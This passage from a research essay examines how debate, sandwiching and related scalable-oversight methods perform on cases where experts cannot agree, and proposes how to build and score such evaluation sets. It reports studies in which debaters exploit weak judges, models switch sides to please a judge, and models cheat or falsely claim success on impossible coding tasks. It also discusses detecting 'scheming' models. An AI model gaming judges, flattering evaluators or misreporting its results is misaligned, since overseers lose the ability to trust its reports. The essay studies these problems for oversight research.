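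Requiring the system to give a reason makes evasion even harder. If the evaluation's makers removed a blood test from a file, they can check whether the system names that test as the missing evidence. If experts disagree over standards, the makers can ask the system to state each standard and the verdict that follows from it, then have the experts who hold that standard check the answer. A system that answers "it depends" on every file would have no correct reason to give for files where nothing is missing and the experts agree.

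## Do scalable oversight methods assume that every question can be settled?

Researchers design scalable oversight methods so that people, or weaker AI models, can supervise AI systems on tasks they could not judge unaided. The 30 split files in the invented example are harder, because even the ten experts could not settle them. The people who proposed debate, one of the best-known methods, expected some questions to stay open and described what an AI system should do about them. But nearly all experiments since have used questions with known answers, so there is little evidence about how these methods would work on the split files.

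### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Both systems see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Developers train both systems to win, with the judge's verdict as the reward. After training, a system can answer questions without holding a debate.

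Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on vacation. One system suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of the passport or compare every advantage of the two places, because each system has a reason to look for the weakest point in the other's case. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie in a debate. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical claim that might hold for some questions and judges but not others.

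"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate on images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image and argued for different digits. They took turns revealing pixels, six in total, to a third program that acted as judge. The judge correctly identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels and 88.9% when the debaters chose the pixels. A lying debater could pick misleading pixels but could not invent any. Each image had a recorded answer, so the judge's decisions could be scored.

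### Sandwiching

To test an oversight method, researchers need a task that the supervisors cannot do alone but that someone else can check. Ajeya Cotra proposed "sandwiching" in 2021 as a way to arrange this, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed it into an experimental design. The AI model's abilities lie between those of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts assess how well they did only at the end.

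In their own experiment, Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with existing answer keys. Participants answered multiple-choice exam questions, or questions on a story of about 5,000 words that they had five minutes to consult. Five people worked on each task, but the results exclude one person from each group who did too well unaided to count as a non-expert.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed reading |
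|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone, but they became too confident. On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%. When the group's combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, its answer was right only 81% of the time. The researchers could see this overconfidence because they had the answers.

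The hypothetical panel could fill the experts' role on the 70 settled files. On the other 30, a non-expert who answered "yes" would pass or fail depending on which of the ten experts marked the answer.

### What the original texts assume

The definition of a right answer, the judge's verdict or the design of the experiments could assume that every question can be settled.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, come closest to defining a right answer. They imagine a person free of bias, with all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think, and suggest treating that person's answer as the goal. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Irving and Askell expect people and cultures to go on disagreeing about which actions are good or bad. They do not claim that everyone would end up with the same answer, and they say it is unclear whether the idea is well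 defined for real people. In their view, an AI system is aligned if it recognises its uncertainty and chooses an action that is reasonable whichever side is right. It can also hand the question back for further deliberation.

The 2018 paper includes a mathematical argument in which every question has a right answer by definition. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast algorithm that outputs "true" or "false". They show that, with perfect play, a debate can then solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. A judge that only checks a single proposed solution is limited to NP, a class that computer scientists believe is much smaller. But they call the argument an analogy, and they also discuss questions that debate cannot settle. For example, two systems cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if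 nobody ever reveals the coin, because the judge has nothing to check. A hospital file whose decisive chart no longer exists poses much the same problem.

A debate normally ends with a winner, which could turn an open question into a definite label. But the original rules let both systems give the same answer, and Irving and Askell permit ties. Irving and colleagues also wanted judges to reward a system that admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. In the vacation debate, a system could argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to rank. Its opponent would then have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets.

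They recognised that systems might learn to claim ignorance about everything if judges accepted the claim too easily. Developers would notice that, but they might miss a system that gives a definite answer when it should admit ignorance, if its opponent can't persuade the judge that the question is open. This second failure would be especially likely on the split files.

The requirement for known answers comes mainly from the experiments, and researchers adopted it deliberately. Irving and Askell explain that debate is for problems with no other source of truth, because developers who had such a source would train on it directly. But nobody can measure whether a debate on such a problem reached the right answer, so known answers come first in their list of requirements for an experiment. Bowman and colleagues also name their use of "unambiguous multiple-choice questions" as a limitation.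 Their participants found the model less helpful, and more inclined to invent things, when a question was open to interpretation. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) had already listed as an open question whether the true side of a debate keeps its advantage when statements are hard to check.

### Experiments with known answers

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues gave the debaters a story that the judge could not read. Debate made the judges more accurate, and optimising the debaters for persuasiveness helped further. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues also tested judges who had the same material as the debaters, and found that debate did not consistently beat asking those judges directly. Debate may therefore help mainly by bringing out evidence that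 the judge lacks. If so, it may do little for a split file when the debaters have only the documents that ten experts have already read.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19 on which the public was divided. Half of the 68 judges had mainstream views about the disease and half had sceptical ones. One of the 121 claims was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Debate between two AI systems raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single AI adviser argued for a randomly chosen side, and accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

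These claims were controversial but resolved in the sense used here, because experts had checked each one against scientific articles and recorded an answer. The study therefore shows that debate can help people with strong opinions recognise an answer that specialists have already reached. It cannot show what effect debate has when specialists are divided.

For the same reason, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used only "objectively verifiable" topics. Its 100 pairs of true and false statements covered ten scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. For each pair, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the true statement and another defended the false one. Each human participant chose a statement, read one debate and chose again.

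Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not improve it (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The gain from debate was statistically significant, but the debate group had begun below the 50% expected from guessing, and with only about 90 people in the group, the final 57.6% is not clearly above 50%. Combining several judges' answers, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

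AI models mostly did not improve as judges. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Many of the models probably knew the relevant facts before the debate, so they had less to gain from it than the human judges did.

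The researchers instructed some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to begin with a correct general belief about the topic, and others with a mistaken one. After the debates, accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% in the first group and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% in the second, so both groups moved further towards what they already believed. Most of the other large models did not behave this way, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% when it began with mistaken beliefs. But if a judge like Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed a split file, two copies with opposite leanings might each become more confident in their own view after reading the same debate.

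### Verdicts as training labels

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied whether debate produces better training labels. One AI model, the proposer, answers a problem and defends its answer. A critic then decides for itself whether to agree. A weaker model reads the exchange and labels the answer correct or incorrect, and developers could use that label as a reward. The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, and a program could check every answer.

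Adding the critic improved the labels for three of five combinations of models and had no detectable effect on the other two. In those three, the labels improved mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. The share of wrong answers it accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong answer is the most harmful mistake in training because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

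Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just repeating them. Elasky and colleagues suggest that developers test for both conditions before relying on debate. The finding rests on only five combinations, so it is more a promising hypothesis than an established rule. The first condition can't be tested directly on the split files, because nobody can say whether a critic who disagrees with the proposer is right. The researchers have not tested whether the benefit extends to tasks that a program can't check.

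Other researchers have since trained models with debate. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker model as judge raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the same year, Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. Reward hacking is when a model earns its reward without doing the intended task.

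### When supervisors can't agree on what good work looks like

Some of the work that developers most want to supervise has no clear standard of success. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) discusses plans to have AI agents do much of the research on making later AI systems safe. Its authors work at the UK AI Security Institute and include Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal. This research would end in an estimate of how likely the next system is to be "scheming", meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. The paper argues that this estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming.

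Their argument concerns tasks "without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". Researchers can't safely release a dangerous system to see what it does, so they study stand-ins, such as a weaker model deliberately trained to misbehave. Somebody then has to judge how much each result reveals about the real system and combine the evidence. Ten papers that each suggest a system is safe look convincing, but they provide much less evidence if they all rely on the same mistaken assumption. And if developers train agents on human approval, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones human reviewers miss.

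Debate could help by narrowing a large question to a smaller one that a person can judge. Bowkis and colleagues reply that some of the smaller questions will still be matters of judgment on which experts disagree. They say that current methods, including debate, assume that one person can judge each part clearly and correctly. This fairly describes how debate should work, since Irving and colleagues (2018) continue the exchange until it reaches a statement the judge can assess correctly. But they do not assume that people can always do this. They call this an empirical question, suggest majority votes among several judges, and accept an honest admission of ignorance where judges fall short.

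These tasks overlap with unresolved cases but are not the same. One of Bowkis and colleagues' examples of mistaken scientific judgment is the aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light travelled through. A panel of those physicists might have agreed unanimously that it existed, and an evaluation set would have included their answer as settled. Adding the cases on which experts disagree would not reveal mistakes that all of them share.

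Bowkis and colleagues are worried about tasks that people judge badly, but they say that most of their proposed follow-up experiments need a substitute task with a known answer. One option is a task that experts can judge easily but non-experts can't, as in sandwiching. Another is research that scientists completed after an AI model's training cutoff, so that the model has to reason about a question that was still open at the cutoff.

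Completed research imitates an open question better than an exam does. But it includes only questions that somebody answered, and those may have been easier or had better evidence than the ones that stayed open. The invented test would have the same bias if its makers dropped the 30 split files.

### Why known answers are still necessary

Consultancy shows why researchers insist on answer keys. In 140 of Rahman and colleagues' sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the AI adviser argued for the wrong one. Judges still had the right answer at the end of only 49.3% of these sessions. With unresolved claims, the researchers would have seen many people change their minds after talking to the AI, but could not have told whether it had informed or misled them.

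Researchers can use questions with known answers to rule out oversight methods, because a method that misleads people on these questions is unlikely to be trustworthy on harder ones. They can also compare methods, such as debate and consultancy, on the same questions. They could not use unresolved cases alone to show that a method improves accuracy.

A good result on questions with known answers does not guarantee a good result on open ones. When two systems debate a settled claim, one of them is right, and there is usually evidence that would expose the other. Debate is supposed to exploit that advantage. In the file about the nurse's delay, both systems may report every fact accurately and differ only over how soon a nurse must call a doctor. Neither has to lie, so a judge's skill at catching lies may not help. A debate method could therefore produce the right verdict on all 70 settled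 files and still leave judges much too sure of their verdicts on the other 30.

### A debate study without right answers

Carro and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that debate experiments rely mostly on questions with known answers. The one exception they named was their own earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), which used moral dilemmas and contested questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. Four AI models debated one another, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winner. The researchers could not calculate the judge's accuracy, so they looked at what influenced its verdicts.

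Speaking order had a large effect. When the second speaker could read the first speaker's latest argument before replying, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in five of the six pairings of models. The results also depended on which models were debating. When both sides wrote their arguments at the same time, OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of its debates, even though the models took turns defending each position.

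The debaters also changed their positions to suit the judge. Before some debates, the researchers described a judge whose views conflicted with a model's earlier position and let the model choose which side to defend. The models often switched to the side the judge would prefer, which they rarely did without such a description. If both debaters in a real oversight system chose the judge's favoured side, the judge might never hear a serious case for the other.

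Even so, the judge was fairly consistent. Across 24 verdicts on the same question, with different debaters and orders, it chose the same side 84.5% of the time on average. The researchers suspected that it was often following its prior opinion, but they had not measured that opinion, so they could not tell whether the debates had changed or strengthened it.

These questions also differed somewhat from the split files, because no panel of specialists had investigated them and some of the moral dilemmas were deliberately unambiguous. The researchers dropped every question on which rewording changed any of the four models' positions, leaving 145 of the original 300. That was reasonable for a study of models' beliefs, but it probably removed many of the most finely balanced questions.

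### What the split files could test

Researchers could use the invented test to check whether debate makes judges too certain, even without knowing the right answers. Suppose they hold ten debates about one split file, each with a new judge. Six judges decide "yes" and four decide "no", and their average confidence is 90%. At most six of the ten verdicts can be correct, so the judges' confidence is at least 30 percentage points too high on average. This check can reveal overconfidence but can't rule it out, because ten judges who all say "yes" could still all be wrong.

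The makers could also ask each judge for a probability before the debate and after every statement. Irving and colleagues suggested a similar measurement to see whether debates converge, and they considered a debate a failure if the judge's view kept swinging to the other side at the end. On an open question, a judge who stays near 50% may have understood the file well. If the judge moves steadily to 95%, the makers should show the winning argument to the ten experts. The debate may have turned up something the panel missed, in which case several experts should change their minds. If none does, the judge's certainty looks unwarranted.

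To measure the effect of persuasive skill, the makers could have a strong system and a weaker one debate each of the 30 split files twice, swapping sides. Suppose the strong system wins 42 of the 60 debates. Then it must have won from both sides on at least 12 files, so the verdict on those files depended on which system argued for which answer. The makers should repeat the exercise on the settled files, where a strong system defending the wrong answer ought to lose. If the strong system wins much more often on the split files, accuracy on the settled ones is a poor guide to how the method handles open questions.

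A similar test changes a detail that should not matter. Irving and Askell suggest debates about which job applicants an employer should interview. Nobody knows the answer for certain, but most people agree that an applicant's name should not affect the decision. The makers could change the nurse's name in the file and check whether the verdict changes.

The effect of forced verdicts on training is harder to measure, but they give a system an incentive to argue for definite answers. Suppose the judge may answer only "yes" or "no", and human judges choose "yes" in 60% of debates about a particular file. A system that argues for "yes" wins 60% of the time, one that argues for "no" wins 40%, and one that argues that the question can't be settled from the file never wins. Training the system to win therefore pushes it to answer "yes" every time, although the judges were divided. If it also learns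 from many such files that only definite answers win, it may give definite answers to new questions that it should leave open.

Adding "unresolved" as a third verdict changes a system's incentive only if judges are willing to use it. A system gains from arguing that a file is unresolved when that argument beats a definite answer more than half the time. The set still has to include settled files, so that a system doesn't gain by calling every file unresolved.

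Some indirect evidence suggests that models handle impossible tasks badly. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests with coding tasks that had no valid solution. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Newer models have replaced both, and the tests don't show whether forced verdicts in training caused the behaviour. Developers could test this by training two copies of the same model on the same debates, one with a yes-or-no verdict and one with the third option, and comparing how often each gives a definite answer to files that lack the decisive evidence.

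No published trial appears to have made that comparison, or to have measured how debate affects judges' certainty on cases that an expert panel investigated and failed to settle. Carro and colleagues (2025) came closest by measuring the effects of speaking order and persuasive skill in debates on contested questions, but their only debate judge was an AI model and they did not train any models on the verdicts.

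## How would such a set be built, step by step?

Researchers can learn little from an unresolved case unless they know what the experts saw, why the experts disagreed and how hard anyone tried to resolve it. Researchers have tried most of the steps needed to collect such cases, but separately and usually for other purposes.

| Step | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|
| Choose cases before knowing how they turn out | Yes, with forecasting questions |
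| Collect private judgments before any discussion | Yes, often |
| Publish the original votes and the reasons for each ruling | Yes, in a few datasets |
| Decide in advance when an investigation ends | Yes, but some of the rules failed |
| Give each case a dated status that can change | Partly, as numbered versions of an answer key |
| Score each status separately | Proposal |
| Store answers and score them if the case is later settled | Yes for forecasts, but a proposal for expert disputes |

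### Choosing the cases and taking the first votes

The makers of the invented test should choose their files before they know which ones will divide the experts. If they ask colleagues for memorable disputes, nobody can tell from the set how common disputes are. If they take only files that ended in a firm verdict, they will miss the unresolved cases they want. They could instead take the first 100 files that a hospital closes after a certain date, and record each file they leave out and why.

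Forecasting researchers have to choose their questions before the events happen. For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents in autumn 2025 to write questions about events due by the end of that year. They kept a question only if an AI checker was "very certainly" confident that another agent could resolve it. Together with checks for quality, ambiguity and duplicates, this cut 14,073 questions to 1,499. Requiring that confidence makes sense for a forecasting test, but it would remove most of the cases wanted here.

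Makers with a small budget may want more disputed files than a random sample would contain. They can include more if they record how many files each one represents. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) did this with tau2-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents handle customers' requests to an airline or a shop. Im drew 120 of 2,160 recorded conversations, partly according to how automatic scoring methods had disagreed about them, and weighted the results to represent all 2,160. Similarly, if two experts quickly check 1,000 files and disagree on 200, the makers could study 50 of those 200 and 50 of the other 800, then count each disputed file four times and each of the others 16 times.

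Each expert should then judge the file alone and in writing, because nobody can reconstruct independent opinions after a discussion. Im's two annotators saw the company's policy, the conversation and the agent's changes to the database, but not the automatic verdicts or the benchmark's answer. For the invented test, the form should also let experts mark several defensible answers or "can't tell", and ask for their confidence and reasons.

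### How many judges per case?

The invented test uses 1,000 judgments, from ten experts on each of 100 files. The same budget would pay for five experts on each of 200 files or 50 experts on each of 20. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) used simulations to find which split best shows that one AI system is better than another.

The researchers started from real data in which several people had rated the same items, such as online comments or chatbot conversations, and estimated how opinion varied from item to item. Their simulator then created items, each with its own probability for every possible answer. The simulated human raters and system A drew their answers from those probabilities. System B drew from a version of the probabilities mixed with random noise, so A was better by design. The researchers tried budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings, with between one and 500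 raters per item, and checked when A's lead became statistically significant.

They compared the systems on four measures, including accuracy against the majority answer and total variation from the raters' answers. The table shows the smallest sufficient budget when system B's probabilities were 30% noise, and the best number of raters per item at that budget.

| Data | Accuracy | Total variation |
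|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Offensiveness of posts | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |
| Job-related tweets, 5 possible answers | 250 ratings, 1 per item | 250 ratings, 40 per item |
| Job-related tweets, 12 possible answers | 500 ratings, 100 per item | 250 ratings, 240 per item |

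In *Building better AI benchmarks*, written for Google, Korn and Welty (2026) use these results to advise that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that reliable results often need more than ten. About 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if the makers balance the number of items against the number of raters per item to suit the measure. More items help most for measuring accuracy against the majority, while more raters per item help most for capturing the range of opinion.

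The advice about raters needs caution. A budget of 1,000 ratings at 120 per item covers only about eight comments. That can work in a simulation where system B gets the same share of noise on every item, but a real system may do well on most files and badly on one type, and a sample of eight could easily miss that type. The simulator also gave each system as many answers per item as there were raters, so some of the benefit of adding raters may come from questioning the systems more often, which costs little. When the researchers looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the lowest p-value, the best number of raters for total variation fell to between one and eight. They could not afford to test their predictions on new ratings.

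Other studies differ on how many ratings to collect. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that one rating on each document gave more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many documents. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for each rater's habits across items. On one measure, this raised the best number of raters for the chatbot safety data from 40 to 100. None of these results came from specialists who spend hours on each file.

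Specialists' time is expensive, so the makers could work in stages. Three of the ten experts, chosen at random, would judge each file first, and the other seven would join only if those three disagreed. If the experts' first votes were the same as their final ones, the first three would agree on all 70 settled files and, by chance, on about six of the 30 split ones. The makers would need about 468 judgments instead of 1,000, but would mistake those six split files for settled ones. Sending a random sample of the agreed files to the full panel would give a rough estimate of how often this happens. The right number of experts for the first stage of this proposal depends on how many hidden disputes the makers can accept.

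### Publishing how a dispute ended

Im's study is a useful example of how to publish adjudication. Two annotators separately answered three yes-or-no questions about each conversation: whether the AI agent handled the request correctly, whether it followed the company's policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. They agreed on 84% of conversations for the first question, 65% for the second and 75% for the third.

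For the policy question, they held one meeting to clarify the criterion and then did one new round of separate judgments, as planned. They decided to judge only the final result, so an agent that broke a rule and then corrected itself would count as compliant. Agreement rose to 74%, but Cohen's kappa stayed at about 0.31 because both annotators now answered "compliant" more often, which makes chance agreement more likely.

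The annotators disagreed on 80 of the 360 labels. They settled these in a meeting, wrote a justification for each and kept a record of their original answers. Im then repeated the main analysis using only the 280 labels they had agreed on independently. The main conclusions held, but the ranking of the automatic scoring methods changed on the policy question, so Im makes no claim about that ranking. Other researchers can repeat the check because Im released the original labels and the written justifications.

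The procedure allowed the annotators to leave a dispute unresolved, but they never did. The sleep technologists in Schaekermann and colleagues' study left 37% of their disputes unresolved. Customer-service disputes may be easier to settle, but the annotators were Im and a colleague, and colleagues may be reluctant to end a meeting without an answer. In the invented test, a private vote after the meeting would show whether anyone had given way without being persuaded.

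### When to stop investigating

If nobody sets a limit in advance, an investigation tends to continue until the experts agree. A set built this way will contain too much agreement, some of it from experts who were tired. The makers of the invented test could close a file once someone has looked for every document that at least two experts asked for, the experts have held one discussion followed by two private votes some weeks apart, and each expert has answered under every competing standard. If the experts still disagree, the file is unresolved as of that date.

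The rule also has to cover what happens if the expected evidence never appears. Bosse and colleagues' questions specified which sources could decide the answer. An expert forecaster checked 100 of the questions by hand, and three had to be annulled, meaning cancelled without an answer. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the sources allowed for the other two did not publish the required figures. All three had passed the filter meant to keep only questions that an agent could resolve. On Metaculus, a forecasting platform where people write the questions, the annulment rate is about 8%.

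The automatic system, which used three copies of Gemini 3 Pro with Claude Opus 4.5 as a tiebreaker, annulled only five of the 1,499 questions. If the expert's 3% is typical, it should have annulled about 45, though this estimate is very rough because the 3% comes from only three cases. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled none, because they tended to accept search results without checking whether the question's rules allowed the source. Some questions therefore received a definite answer when they should have had none. In the invented test, a person should check a random sample of closed files, including those on which nobody disagreed.

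An annulled question differs from an unresolved case because the event may have a definite outcome even though the agreed way of finding it out has failed. The makers should give such files a separate status, "void", so that faulty questions do not inflate the apparent amount of expert disagreement.

### A complete record

The table shows what the makers might record for the file about the nurse's delay.

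| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| File | No. 47, version 2 |
| Question | Did the nurse's delay in calling a doctor fall below an acceptable standard? |
| How chosen | One of the first 100 files that the hospital closed after 1 January 2026 |
| Evidence seen | Nursing notes, telephone log and drug chart. The blood pressure chart is missing. |
| Agreed facts | The patient became worse at 14:10 and the nurse called at 14:45. |
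| First private vote, 2 March | 7 yes, 3 no. Four experts considered both answers defensible. |
| Vote after discussion, 16 March | 6 yes, 4 no. One expert changed from yes to no. |
| Second private vote, 4 May | 6 yes, 4 no, with no changes |
| Reasons for "yes" | Nurses must call within 15 minutes. |
| Reasons for "no" | Nurses may use their judgment for up to an hour. |
| Answers under each standard | 15 minutes: 10 of 10 say unacceptable. Judgment: 9 of 10 say acceptable, and one needs the chart. |
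| Work done | 15 expert-hours reading alone and 10 in discussion. On 9 April the hospital confirmed that it had destroyed the chart. |
| Status | Open, standard disputed, since 4 May 2026 |
| What would settle it | Proof of which standard applied at this hospital on that day. A rule adopted later would not be enough. |
| Next review | 4 May 2027 |
| Stored AI answer, 1 June | "Yes", 85% confident. Predicts that 9 of 10 experts would say yes. |
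| Paired file | No. 47B, which states a 15-minute rule and a 40-minute wait |

The record shows that nine of the ten experts can answer under both standards without the missing chart, so the chart is not the main problem. It also shows that the stored AI answer overestimated agreement among the experts. The makers can score that estimate now, even though the question itself is still open. Anyone who judges the file later should see the evidence but not the votes or reasons, so that their opinion is independent.

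The status then determines how the makers score a system.

| Status | When to use it | What to score |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | All experts agree, in private as well as in the meeting | Right, wrong and "can't tell" answers, reported separately |
| Open, evidence missing | The experts name something that would decide the case | Whether the system names it too |
| Open, standard disputed | The experts agree once someone specifies a standard | The verdict under each standard, and the predicted split |
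| Open, cause unclear | The experts disagree and nobody has found out why | Nothing yet, but store the system's probability |
| Void | The question or its rule for finding the answer is faulty | Nothing, but report how many there are |
| Settled later | New evidence or a ruling decides an open case | Only answers stored before the decision became public |

Suppose 12 of the 30 split files lack evidence, 14 involve a disputed standard, and four have no clear reason for the split. The makers might report that a system was right on 63 of 70 settled files, named the missing evidence in eight of the 12 files, and gave the correct verdict under both standards in nine of the 14. They should not add these numbers because they measure different abilities.

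### Challenging a recorded answer

Experts can also agree on a wrong answer, so there must be a way to reopen even settled cases. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) introduces a procedure called audit-then-score for claims in long research reports written by AI. If an AI fact-checker disagrees with the recorded label, it must submit its verdict with evidence and reasons. An auditor compares these with the recorded reasons and changes the label if the fact-checker's argument is stronger. The researchers score the fact-checker only after the audit, and report which version of the benchmark they used.

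In a test of the procedure, specialists with PhD-level training checked reports in their own fields, where 143 claims with known answers were hidden among the others. Working alone, the specialists classified 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. After three rounds of auditing increasingly capable fact-checkers, they reached 90.9%. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* explains that an auditor can compare two written cases instead of finding and interpreting all the evidence alone.

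The researchers had planted errors in 120 of the 143 hidden claims, so calling every claim unsupported would have scored 84%. At least 33 of the specialists' 56 initial mistakes were planted errors that they missed. Auditing clearly helped them find such errors, but their final score was only seven points higher than they would have got by rejecting every claim. Some of the gain may have come from spending more time on each claim.

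In the first round of audits, the fact-checker was right and the specialist wrong on 28% of the hidden claims, and specialists accepted the correction in four-fifths of those cases. The specialist was right and the fact-checker wrong on another 16%, and specialists gave up their correct answer in about one in six of those. Both were wrong on 11% without disagreeing, and the procedure can't find such mistakes until a fact-checker disputes them.

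The three rounds of audits took about a third of the experts' total time, since fewer claims needed attention each round. In a simulation where experts audited only a random half of the disputes, accuracy still reached 85.3%. But repeated revisions could gradually fit the labels to the fact-checkers' habits, so Huang and colleagues plan a new expert review whenever changes affect more than 5% of the verdicts.

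The makers of the invented test would have to adapt the procedure for unresolved cases. Huang and colleagues let experts label a claim "inconclusive", but combined this label with "contradictory" for scoring. A system therefore gets the same credit whether it identifies a gap in the literature or evidence against the claim. The auditor also needs a third option besides accepting or rejecting a challenge. If a system finds signs of a rare drug reaction in a settled file, the auditor could mark the file "open" until the full panel has considered the new evidence.

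### Storing answers until a case is settled

The makers can ask systems about an open case today and score their answers if someone later settles it. Bosse and colleagues did this by collecting evidence for each question in October 2025, having models estimate probabilities from it, and determining the outcomes in January 2026. They used the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.134 and GPT-5 averaged 0.149. Gemini 3 Pro came out after they had collected the evidence, but they could still include it because they had saved what the earlier model had found.

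Expert disputes have no set date for resolution, and some last for decades. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, which software uses to create and check digital signatures. Each curve depended on a "seed" number that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied without explanation, and some people suspected that the agency had chosen the seeds so that it could secretly break the system. In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, Valsorda repeated as a rumour the usual story that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had produced the seeds from English sentences, and announced a bounty for anyone who could find those sentences.

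The story was wrong. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reported that the company's AI model had traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from the time on a computer's clock. The model took less than 30 minutes, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026), and nobody had told it about the sentences. Valsorda wrote a separate version of the generator and reproduced the published seeds from times in 1997 and 1998, as described in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). Generating the seeds this way gave the NSA too little choice to aim for a small class of secretly weak curves.

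Suppose a test maker had two systems estimate in 2023 the probability that the seeds came from sentences. One system gave 90% and the other gave 40%. The maker could now calculate their Brier scores as 0.81 and 0.16. If the maker had recorded the usual story as the reference label in 2023, the first system would have appeared better for three years.

A record of this case would need two statuses. The origin of the seeds is settled, but Valsorda found no good explanation for why NIST published only about half of the valid seeds the generator produces. The origin was easier to settle than many expert disputes because anyone can run the generator and compare its output with the published numbers, whereas no similar check could show how long a nurse may wait before calling a doctor.

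For delayed scoring to work, the makers have to save the exact question, the evidence provided, the system's full answer and probability, the model version, its tools and the date. They may not be able to put the question to the same model again, since developers withdraw old models. They could also publish a digital fingerprint of the saved answers so outsiders can later confirm nobody altered them.

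Once the solution is public, new answers are much weaker evidence that a model can solve the case. A model trained in 2027 may have been trained on text about the clock, and an older model may find it through a web search. Bosse and colleagues instructed their models to assume the date on which the evidence was collected, but that can't remove what a model learned in training. The makers should therefore score only answers saved before the solution was published. Later models could also learn the experts' votes and reasons if the published records include them, so the makers could keep some records private until they stop using the files.

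### Which open cases get settled?

The cases that people eventually settle are a biased sample of those that were open. The question about the seeds was settled because they had left a pattern that a computer could check, and because enough people cared about them to fund a reward. If someone had produced the seeds by rolling dice, no calculation could have shown it, and the question would probably still be open. A system's score on settled questions therefore mostly reflects its performance on questions whose answers leave evidence.

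The correct answer can also affect whether a case gets settled. Suppose the question in 20 of the 30 split files is whether an infection contributed to a death, and the correct answer is "yes" in ten of them. A stored blood sample can prove an infection but rarely rule one out, so new tests settle eight of the ten "yes" files and only one of the ten "no" files. A system that always answered "yes" would be right on eight of the nine settled files, or 89%, but on only half of all 20.

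The makers can reduce this bias by choosing ten open files at random and paying for a much deeper investigation of each, including those that look hopeless. Whether one of these files gets settled will then no longer depend on whether it attracted interest or money. Some will stay open, and for these the makers can report only the range of accuracy that remains possible. For every other open file, the makers should record in advance what evidence could settle it and whether that evidence could support either answer or only one.

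### Using the cases in training

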